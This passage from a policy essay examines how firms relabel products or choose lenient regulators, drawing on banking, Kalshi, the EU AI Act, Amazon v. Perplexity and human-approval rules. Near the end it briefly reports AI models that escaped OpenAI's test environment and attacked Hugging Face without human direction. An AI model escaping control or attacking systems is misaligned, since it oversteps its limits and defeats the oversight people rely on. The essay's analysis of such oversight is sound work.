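A rule strict enough to catch every such change would cover very many businesses. A hospital with two engineers might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, but it could not test whether the result helps people make biological weapons. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". Schnurr has a similar concern about Article 25, which on a broad reading could make a university the provider of a high-risk system if its staff use a general assistant to draft exam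 questions and model answers.

This argument is much stronger for the systemic-risk duties than for the documentation duties. Endal and colleagues, who work for or advise companies that build on other firms' models, call the documentation duties manageable because most of these companies need such records anyway. The hospital could describe the letters it used and how it removed patients' names, but it could not meet the systemic-risk duties. Setting a lower threshold for documentation than for risk testing would therefore answer much of the objection.

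Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third line but adding a short check of the likely consequences. A modifier below the line would still become the provider if the check revealed major risks. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not usually trigger the duties, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would. The proposal is weak because the modifier would carry out the check and benefit from finding nothing. Even an honest modifier could miss the danger. Someone who trains a model on insecure code, for example, would expect it to write insecure code, not to give malicious advice on other subjects.

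The original developer is usually better equipped to find such effects, and it could test each modified version that customers create through its interface. But once it has published the weights, it cannot know which versions exist.

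## Choosing among regulators and levels of government

A firm's legal category often determines which authority supervises it, as well as what it must do. Two authorities can enforce nearly identical rules differently because one has more examiners, judges the same evidence more strictly, or depends on the firms it supervises for income. A firm may therefore want a different category even if its duties would stay the same.

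In the earlier example of software for schools, relabelling paid when the chance of a penalty was below 17%. Suppose the relabelled product has a 24% chance of being penalised by a strict regulator and a 12% chance by a lenient one. The company would keep the heavier label under the strict regulator and drop it under the lenient one, although the law and the $100 million penalty are the same.

### Countrywide, AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

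American banks can choose among several kinds of charter, and the charter determines the supervisor. In 2006 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised the national bank owned by the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial, and the Federal Reserve supervised Countrywide itself. That November, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), Countrywide confirmed that it would give up the national charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a federal thrift, a savings bank that lends mainly for homes. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated thrifts, approved the change and became the supervisor of both the bank and its parent in March 2007.

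Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the new charter matched the company's focus on property lending (National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*). The company did focus on property lending, but the switch also brought lighter treatment. For example, HousingWire reports that Countrywide's old supervisors required it to record a loss as soon as it eased the terms of a loan. Under the OTS, it could avoid this by showing that the collateral was still strong, and by June it was easing the terms of about 2,000 loans a month. A newspaper account, *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), reports that Countrywide switched because it felt pressure from its existing supervisors, and that the OTS had promised more flexible oversight.

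The OTS had a financial reason to attract and keep large lenders. Its budget came from fees that thrifts paid twice a year, and *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report, explains that the fees depended partly on a thrift's size. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied more than a tenth of the agency's revenue. *Neglect and Inaction*, by the Center for Responsible Lending, a group that campaigns against abusive lending, argues that such fees led regulators to treat banks as customers and made them reluctant to act against any bank that could leave. But the group makes the same complaint about the Comptroller, which also relied on fees and which Countrywide was trying to leave. Fees alone therefore cannot explain why the OTS was the more attractive supervisor.

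The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the insurance group AIG, which nearly failed in 2008 over its credit default swaps, because AIG owned a savings bank. That bank had assets of $1.1 billion, according to the agency's testimony (OTS, 2010), while the whole group had about $1 trillion in 2008. Digital Insurance's *AIG Bailout* notes that AIG had not adopted the holding-company structure that would have put it under the Federal Reserve, which had stronger powers over such groups.

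The OTS said in its defense that nobody regulated the market for credit derivatives, which limited what it could do about AIG's swaps (*Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms*). Its acting director later conceded that in 2004 the agency "should have taken an entirely different approach", in testimony that Consumer Watchdog reproduces. AIG is weaker evidence of regulator shopping than Countrywide because owning a savings bank brought it more federal oversight, even if that oversight was poor. Without the bank, AIG would have had no federal supervisor for the group as a whole.

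In 2008 the government seized three of the largest thrifts under the OTS, including Washington Mutual and IndyMac. Two months before IndyMac failed, a senior OTS official let it backdate $18 million of new capital so that it would appear well capitalised at the end of March. Congress abolished this lenient supervisor in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the other federal bank regulators. The Treasury had also wanted to phase out the thrift charter. The Center for Responsible Lending's *The Second S&L Scandal* supported that plan, but Congress kept the charter as a separate category. Congress also barred banks under serious enforcement orders from changing charters unless their regulators agreed, which dealt more directly with firms that switch to escape pressure.

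The failures do not prove that the OTS was unusually lax. Thrifts held mostly mortgages and would have suffered in a housing crash under any supervisor. Risky lenders may also have chosen the OTS, in which case its firms would have failed more often even if its examiners were as strict as those at other regulators.

### Two examiners for the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues 2013, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) gets around this problem by comparing the ratings that the same bank received from two supervisors. State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The law requires the two to take turns examining many of these banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. Examiners rate the bank each time from 1 (best)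 to 5.

Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

The schedule determined whether federal or state examiners visited a bank next, so the difference cannot come from weak banks choosing lenient supervisors. Changes in the banks themselves are also an unlikely explanation, because thousands of them would have had to deteriorate just before federal visits and recover before state ones. More recently, *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study supervisors' strictness early in the financial crisis, and reports that banks due for different examiners looked similar beforehand.

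The rotation does not show which examiner was right, because state officials may know local borrowers better and have good grounds for leniency. But Agarwal and colleagues found that banks whose state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones were more likely to get into severe trouble later. That suggests the state examiners were missing or excusing real problems.

They traced the gap to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" through which officials move to jobs in the industry. A supervisor can therefore be lenient without wanting anything from the firm, which matters for AI because many of the authorities are new and short of specialists. The study is limited as evidence about arbitrage because they did not measure how many banks changed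 charters to get an easier examiner, and the sample left out lenders of Countrywide's size.

### Event contracts

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a specified event happens. On Kalshi, an American trading platform, a customer might pay $60 for 100 contracts that each pay $1 if a team wins on Sunday. The customer gets $100 if the team wins and nothing if it loses. A $60 bet with a sportsbook can have the same result.

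Sportsbooks need state licences, and most states forbid them to take bets from people under 21. Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, a kind of derivative. Federal law gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on an exchange it has approved, so Kalshi would be free from state gambling law if its contracts counted as swaps. The Dodd-Frank Act widened the definition of a swap. It also lets the CFTC ban event contracts on subjects such as gaming and war if they are contrary to the public interest, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains.

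Kalshi's customers trade with one another at a market price, whereas a sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet. But that difference matters more to the company's finances than to a customer who wants to bet on a game. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, also notes that Kalshi itself sometimes takes part in the trades.

Federal appeals courts disagree about who is right.

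| Court | States concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | New Jersey | The state cannot regulate Kalshi's sports contracts |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | Nevada | The contracts are sports wagers, not swaps |
| Sixth Circuit, September 2026 | Ohio and Tennessee | Kalshi gets no protection from state regulators |
| Fourth Circuit, November 2026 | Maryland | State gambling law may still apply |

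The Maryland decision was 2–1, and the two judges in the majority gave different reasons (Raymond, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, 2026). The dissenting judge would have held that the contracts are swaps. In a separate September ruling, the Ninth Circuit also sided with two Native American tribes that wanted to keep the contracts off their lands. New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to review its defeat (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026), and by early November the Court had three petitions in two of the cases.

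The CFTC has taken Kalshi's side. By June it had sued eight states, including New York and Illinois, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* (2026). It sued Utah in October, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies. That month the CFTC also proposed to classify sports event contracts, but not sportsbook wagers, as swaps (VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026)). Different governments could then regulate two bets on the same team with the same stake and payout.

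On 4 December the CFTC replaced its rule on gaming contracts, which the Ninth Circuit had read as a complete ban. The new rule, described in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026), allows most contracts on the results of professional and college games but forbids contracts on matters such as injuries and referees' decisions. Kalshi's lawyer told the court that the change made the court's reading of the old rule moot. He has a good argument on that point, because the judges had said this part of their holding would last only until the CFTC changed the rule. The new rule does much less to weaken their separate conclusion that the contracts are not swaps, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

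Sieroty quotes a Macquarie analyst's estimate that customers traded $18.8 billion of sports contracts in November, slightly more than Americans bet through online sportsbooks. The analyst also counted $872 million of trading on a prediction market run by DraftKings, one of the biggest sportsbooks. DraftKings can therefore sell bets under state licences and similar contracts under the federal label. This is stronger evidence of arbitrage than the success of a new company with a new kind of exchange.

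The CFTC may hold its position because it wants wider jurisdiction for its own sake and because the Trump administration favours these markets. Fees do not explain the position, since Congress funds the agency from the general budget. A later administration could reverse the policy, as happened repeatedly with broadband.

### Federal override of state AI laws

The choice between levels of government depends on whether Congress overrides state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. A Senate compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on certain subjects, including child safety, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics objected that almost any child-safety law could fail that condition. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the entire ban.

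That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal bill to override them. The bill was to exempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own purchases of AI. The order itself could not override any state law, because only Congress or an agency acting under a statute can do that.

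Exceptions of this kind make a statute's label valuable to legislators. California's SB 243 (2025) requires companion chatbot companies to have a plan for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and it adds protections for minors, such as reminders to take a break. If Congress exempted laws "relating to" child safety from preemption, California could argue that the whole statute survives, while a chatbot company would reply that only the parts about minors do. Legislators introduced the bill before the federal exceptions appeared, so they did not choose its subject to fit them.

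If federal law preempted state AI regulation but made exceptions for child safety and government purchasing, a future state legislature could use those exceptions to regulate frontier AI. It could require developers to test frontier models for harm to children, knowing that most of the work would also apply to adults. Or it could have the state buy AI only from developers that publish a safety framework. Companies would have the opposite incentive, to argue that a state's child-safety law is really AI regulation. A court would have to judge the law by what it does, as it would a relabelled product.

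In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A vague override lets a company argue that almost any state duty concerns frontier safety and therefore no longer applies.

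As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws, so the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand. The main federal arrangement for frontier developers is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. Under it, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord cannot displace state law, so a company that hires an auditor under it will still need the yearly audits that Illinois requires.

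The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence." The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that federal agencies must use the term but that the legal definition has not changed, so the new name does not move any product into another category.

The accord creates a smaller version of the OTS problem, because each company hires its own auditor. A company that found its auditor too strict could look for another at the end of the contract. How easily it could switch may depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027. Anthropic's leaked bill would have created a similar problem, because the evaluators of its models would not have needed a licence.

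### The AI Office and national authorities

In the EU, national authorities supervise most AI systems. Since the 2026 amendments, however, the AI Office alone has supervised systems that come from the same provider or corporate group as the model they are built on, except for products under Annex I. The table shows how this applies to products built on one developer's model.

| Product | Supervisor under the AI Act |
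|---|---|
| The model itself | AI Office |
| A hiring assistant from the model's developer | AI Office |
| The same assistant from the developer's subsidiary | AI Office |
| The same assistant from an unrelated start-up | National authorities for the assistant, AI Office for the model |
| A diagnostic device from the model's developer | National authorities for the device, AI Office for the model |

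Two hiring assistants that customers could not tell apart could therefore have different supervisors if the model's own provider built only one of them. A developer that preferred national authorities could license its model to an independent company and let that company sell the assistant under its own name. The developer would give up control of the product and part of the revenue, which seems a lot to lose for a different supervisor. Moving the product to a subsidiary would sacrifice less but would not change the supervisor, because the amendments cover the whole corporate group.

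A start-up can also change regulators without meaning to. If it fine-tunes someone else's model heavily enough to become the provider of the modified version, it is the provider of both the model and the assistant built on it. On a literal reading, supervision of the assistant then moves from national authorities to the AI Office.

Within the national track, a provider has less room to choose a lenient country than Countrywide had to choose a lenient agency. Under the EU's data protection law, a company deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main European base, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. The AI Act follows product-safety law instead, so the authority in any of the 27 EU countries where a system is on sale can investigate it, even if another country's authority is weak.

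Cases where supervision is divided may be harder. Suppose a start-up's AI agent, built on another company's model, deletes a customer's records. The fault could lie in the model, which the AI Office supervises, or in the permissions the start-up gave the agent, which a national authority oversees. That authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model, but this takes time. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents blur the division of responsibility and that the split could delay intervention. They also doubt that governments can easily supply the technical expertise and money that supervision needs.

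### One regulator or several

The shortage of experts is the best argument for a single regulator. Few people can test whether a frontier model would help someone attack a power grid, and 27 national authorities would have to compete with one another, and with AI companies, to hire them. A single regulator can also give a firm one answer. Kalshi has no such answer, since the same contract is lawful in New Jersey for now but has led to felony charges in Utah.

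Supporters of having several regulators point out that a single regulator's mistake would apply everywhere. When the US consumer bureau decided that many wage advances were not credit, California continued to treat them as loans. States can also try different rules, as Illinois will with its audits. Researchers may learn less from those audits than expected, because a frontier developer will probably run one safety programme for the whole country, leaving no unaudited version of the company for comparison.

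Experience in banking suggests that the number of regulators matters less than whether a firm can choose among them. Countrywide had several possible supervisors and left the ones it disliked. A state bank examined alternately by state and federal regulators also has two supervisors, but a lenient state examiner cannot prevent the next federal examination. Giving two regulators authority over the same firm costs more and may lead to contradictory demands, but the firm cannot avoid the stricter one.

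The EU has moved away from that kind of overlap for the largest developers. The original AI Act gave the AI Office power over systems built on a provider's own model without expressly making it the only supervisor. That authority is now exclusive, so a German regulator who thinks the AI Office is too lenient with a developer's AI hiring assistant cannot open a case under the Act. The regulator can press the AI Office to act or leave the matter to officials who enforce other laws, such as data protection and anti-discrimination law.

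## Presenting an agent as a tool, a user's representative or a service

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out over many steps, using other software. If a customer asks a shopping agent for noise-cancelling headphones under $150, it might compare 20 models, log in to a shop with the customer's saved password and pay. Comparison sites, browsers and payment companies used to do parts of this job, and the customer did the rest. The law has a category for each of them, and an agent that does the whole job partly fits all of those categories.

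The developer of an agent that makes purchases can describe it as the user's tool, like a browser, or as the user's representative, like an assistant sent out with a credit card. The developer can also say that it is itself providing a service to the user, as a travel agency does. The software can be identical in each case, but the description affects who legally made the purchase.

### Who bought the headphones

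Suppose the agent misreads a listing and buys a $1,500 pair, and the shop refuses to take it back. Mistakes like this are realistic. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial at the Wall Street Journal in which an agent running a vending machine lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

If the agent is a tool, the customer bought the headphones, much as if they had clicked the wrong button. American contract law tends to take this view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by 49 states, lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. The customer would owe the shop $1,500 and could recover the money from the developer only on separate grounds, such as a defect in the product.

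If the agent is a representative, the $150 limit matters more. A person is generally not bound by a purchase that exceeds their representative's authority, unless that person gave the shop reason to believe the representative had it. A human representative who overstepped would have to compensate the shop. Representatives also owe loyalty, so they cannot secretly take commission from a headphone maker. But software has no money and cannot owe duties, so under this description nobody owes the shop compensation or the user loyalty unless the developer accepts a representative's obligations.

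Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its website chatbot by arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called that argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him.

If the developer provides a shopping service, it has to take reasonable care, and buying a $1,500 pair on a $150 budget would be hard to defend. The developer would also be the party dealing with the shop, so it might need the shop's permission.

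A developer may prefer to describe its agent differently in different disputes. Calling the agent a tool limits the developer's liability for bad purchases, while calling it the user's representative supports the argument that shops should admit the agent wherever they admit the customer. The developer's advertising will probably describe the agent as a service, because people pay a monthly fee to have their shopping done.

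### Agents under EU law

Calling an agent a tool, a user's representative or a service makes little difference to whether the EU AI Act applies. The Act has no category called "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. The definition covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes both agents that ask before each action and agents that never ask. It also covers systems whose outputs influence "physical or virtual environments", as an agent's do when it sends an e-mail or places an order.

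Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that can call other software. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency requirements. The shopping agent would normally be treated like the meeting summariser, although the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities still apply to it.

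An agent's use can change from one request to the next. A business might ask the same agent to choose headphones and then a freelance designer. The second task comes close to Annex III, which covers recruitment and access to self-employment. The developer has to classify the agent before selling it and cannot yet know which of these requests customers will make.

Developers of agents have an unusually strong reason to avoid the high-risk label. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that many tasks given to agents have no single correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance efficiency against fairness. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. The high-risk label would make such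 an agent unlawful to sell, so even an expensive restructuring to avoid it could be worthwhile.

An agent that avoids the high-risk label is still subject to other EU laws, because many of them apply to particular actions. The table gives examples from Nannini and colleagues' survey.

| What the agent does | EU law that may apply |
|---|---|
| Reads e-mails or a customer's order history | General Data Protection Regulation |
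| Connects to a payment system | Payment services law |
| Publishes posts on a platform | Digital Services Act |
| Gives investment advice | Financial markets law (MiFID II) |
| Writes code that goes into a digital product | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Suggests a diagnosis from patient records | Medical Devices Regulation |

Nannini and colleagues therefore advise developers to start by listing everything the agent can do, the data it handles and the people it affects. Such a list leaves less room for relabelling than a general description, because an agent that can send payments can do so whether its developer calls it an assistant or a browser. Relabelling is still possible, since each of these laws has its own categories. A developer could argue, for instance, that it supplies software to people who make payments and is not itself a payment service.

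Claims about autonomy can also affect how the underlying model is classified. The AI Office has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it as a systemic-risk model. A developer that advertises its agent as able to work for days without help may be giving the Commission evidence for that designation.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the United States, a dispute over a shopping agent much like the one in the example has reached a federal appeals court. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with a built-in agent called the Assistant. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would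 have let Amazon block it.

In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) complained that the company was deliberately evading detection and putting customers' data at risk, and that Comet did not offer shoppers the option to add an item to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

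Amazon presented Perplexity's shopping agent as an outside company entering its computers. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court the agent acted no differently from a person using a web browser. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, adds that Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the agent as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity thus presented the agent in court as a tool, although its public statement of November 2025, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, had presented such agents as representatives, likening them to employees whom customers are free to hire.

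In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of a federal trial court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. She found "strong evidence" that it had entered them with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She relied on an earlier case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook for its users. The court in that case ruled that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own.

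The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order the same month. When it heard the case in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to the Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the court cancelled the order. It reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so the party accessing Amazon had to be either the user or Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots there and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also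 worried that a broader reading could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI browser.

Even if the agent is a tool, it could be the user's or Perplexity's, because the user chooses the goal but Perplexity's servers work out the steps. The court resolved this by asking which computer contacted Amazon, which is a reasonable way to read a law about breaking into computers. Its reasoning is less convincing under the Californian law, which can also cover a person who causes unauthorised access. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause such access, but the court held that the two claims must succeed or fail together.

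The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether the answer would change if an agent had more autonomy or a different technical design. Some agents, for example, use a browser on the developer's servers. The customer would get the same headphones, but the developer's computers would contact the shop. Ropes & Gray conclude that an agent is less likely to raise problems under the hacking law if the user's device stays the point of contact with the other company's site. A company could therefore turn a service into a tool for this purpose by moving the browser to the customer's laptop. The change has some substance because the login then happens on the customer's machine, but the developer still receives screenshots of the account.

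Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MLex, the company argued that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

The appeals court had ruled only on the temporary order, so the case went back to the trial court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's servers directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

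Amazon has a better chance under contract law, because the appeals court said its ruling did not stop Amazon from enforcing its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites a precedent involving hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important appeal under the hacking law, but a trial court later found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

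Describing an agent as only a tool protects its developer from hacking law, but it can shift the blame to the customer, who is then the one breaking the shop's terms. Amazon made this point when it blocked Muse, a new agent from Meta, the day before it filed the amended complaint. Muse users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

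Amazon prefers to call Muse a service. Its spokesperson compared the agent to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Those concerns would matter however Muse was described. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, which is mainly a commercial concern. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

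### Clinical software that a doctor can check

The fact that the user directed the Assistant helped Perplexity in court. Several other laws explicitly require a person's involvement for lighter duties to apply, so a developer may be able to change a product's category by adding an approval step.

EU data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied to lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding on a loan. The restriction therefore still applies to such a score even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

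Since 2016, software that supports clinicians has not counted as a medical device under American law if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decision. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A program that suggests three drugs and gives the guideline and test results behind each could qualify.

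The last condition requires the maker to intend that clinicians be able to review the software's reasoning, but it does not require proof that they actually do. In 2022 guidance, the FDA tried to make the condition more realistic by excluding software for urgent decisions, since a doctor with a deteriorating patient has no time to review the reasoning. In January 2026, the agency relaxed a different limit and stopped enforcing the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

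Language models make independent review harder. A model can cite the right guideline and still give an explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) also suggests that clinicians miss errors even when they could catch them. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, received written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received unaltered advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors had the patient's details and were free to disagree with the advice.

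An agent that prescribed the drug itself would fall outside the exemption, which covers only support for a professional's decision. Its developer could instead have the agent propose the prescription and require a doctor to click "approve". The doctor would then be making the decisions if they considered each case, but if they cleared 40 prescriptions at the end of a shift, the agent would still be making most of them.

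### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 in effect leaves firms to judge for themselves how much their staff rely on software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates have had to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score override other conclusions, including a person's.

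An employer can therefore conclude that the law does not apply if its recruiters consider the score alongside interviews and references. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight the recruiters gave the score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

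The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have used one but left recruiters enough discretion to fall outside the definition. Some may have been in breach, or have published an audit that the students could not find. The law does not require employers to declare or explain an exemption, so outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

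Employers also had a financial reason to interpret the law narrowly. A first violation costs at most $500, while a published audit showing that a tool favours white candidates could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination.

The city's enforcement did little to settle who was covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors could not always establish how an employer used its tool either, so some of these cases may not have been violations. But the difference suggests that the department was missing cases it could have investigated.

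The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring providers to register exempt systems, so a regulator can at least distinguish a provider that claims an exemption from one that has registered nothing.

### When approval changes the risk

Approval reduces risk if the person can recognise a bad action and stop it before it causes harm. The headphone buyer sees the model, price and seller on a final screen and knows their own budget, so they would probably notice a charge of $1,500 and could stop it. They would be much less likely to notice that the agent had sent their password to a fraudulent site, because the screen would not show it.

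Approval can also fail when the reviewer has no strong view of the right answer. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job applicants with help from a simulated AI. When the AI strongly preferred applicants of one race, people followed its preference up to about 90% of the time. Under New York's rules, an employer might describe such reviewers as exercising their own discretion, even though they removed very little of the AI's bias.

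Some of the best evidence on agents comes from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the actions for which it asked permission. Users may have been approving requests without checking them, or most of the actions may have been harmless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the user refuses 70, those 70 could include all ten dangerous requests or none of them. The approval rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how much protection the user provides.

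Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been replacing routine approval with closer attention when something looked wrong. A rule that counted only approvals would treat this change as a loss of oversight, even though oversight may have improved. These figures come from one company's coding agent, and programmers can usually undo a bad edit more easily than a customer can recover a payment.

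A better test would be to insert known errors among the agent's requests and count how many the reviewer catches. A developer that claims a lighter category because doctors check its software could run this test before selling the software and repeat it under a normal workload. Doctors who caught nine out of ten planted errors would be reducing the risk, but if they caught only one in ten, their approval would have changed the software's classification with little effect on its risk.

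Even a careful reviewer can judge only the actions that an agent submits. The models that left OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 acted without human direction, so an approval screen would have helped only if they had been unable to act without approval. Similarly, if a shopping agent holds the customer's password and card details and can complete a purchase without confirmation, the customer has to rely on it to ask first. A bank that refuses any payment the customer has not confirmed lets the customer stop the purchase whatever the agent does.

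## Writing definitions that follow function

A firm can easily avoid legal duties by relabeling its product when the law attaches those duties to a description, a contract or an approval button. A functional definition attaches them to what the product does, so the firm has to give up part of the function to avoid them. No definition does this perfectly, and how easily a firm can escape one depends on what it refers to, what it measures, who applies the test and when.

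### What to name, what to measure, who decides and when

Lawmakers have called the most advanced models "dual-use foundation models", "frontier models" and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these terms are not synonyms. Developers can most easily escape a term that refers to one kind of product. If a law covered only "chatbots", a developer could offer the same model as an agent that works through e-mail. A law that covered any model able to do a wide range of tasks would prevent this, but a court might have to decide how wide the range must be.

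California's SB 53 uses training compute to determine which models it covers, but the incidents developers must report are defined mostly by harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. A definition based on harm is hard to evade, since a firm can hardly relabel 50 deaths. But it takes effect only after the damage, and it misses attacks that could have done much more harm than they did.

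A firm is usually the first to apply the definition to itself, but someone else has to update it. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general change which developers it covered by issuing regulations. According to the California Assembly's account of later amendments, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report in which the state's technology department recommends changes. So if developers find a way around the definition, California needs a new statute, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself.

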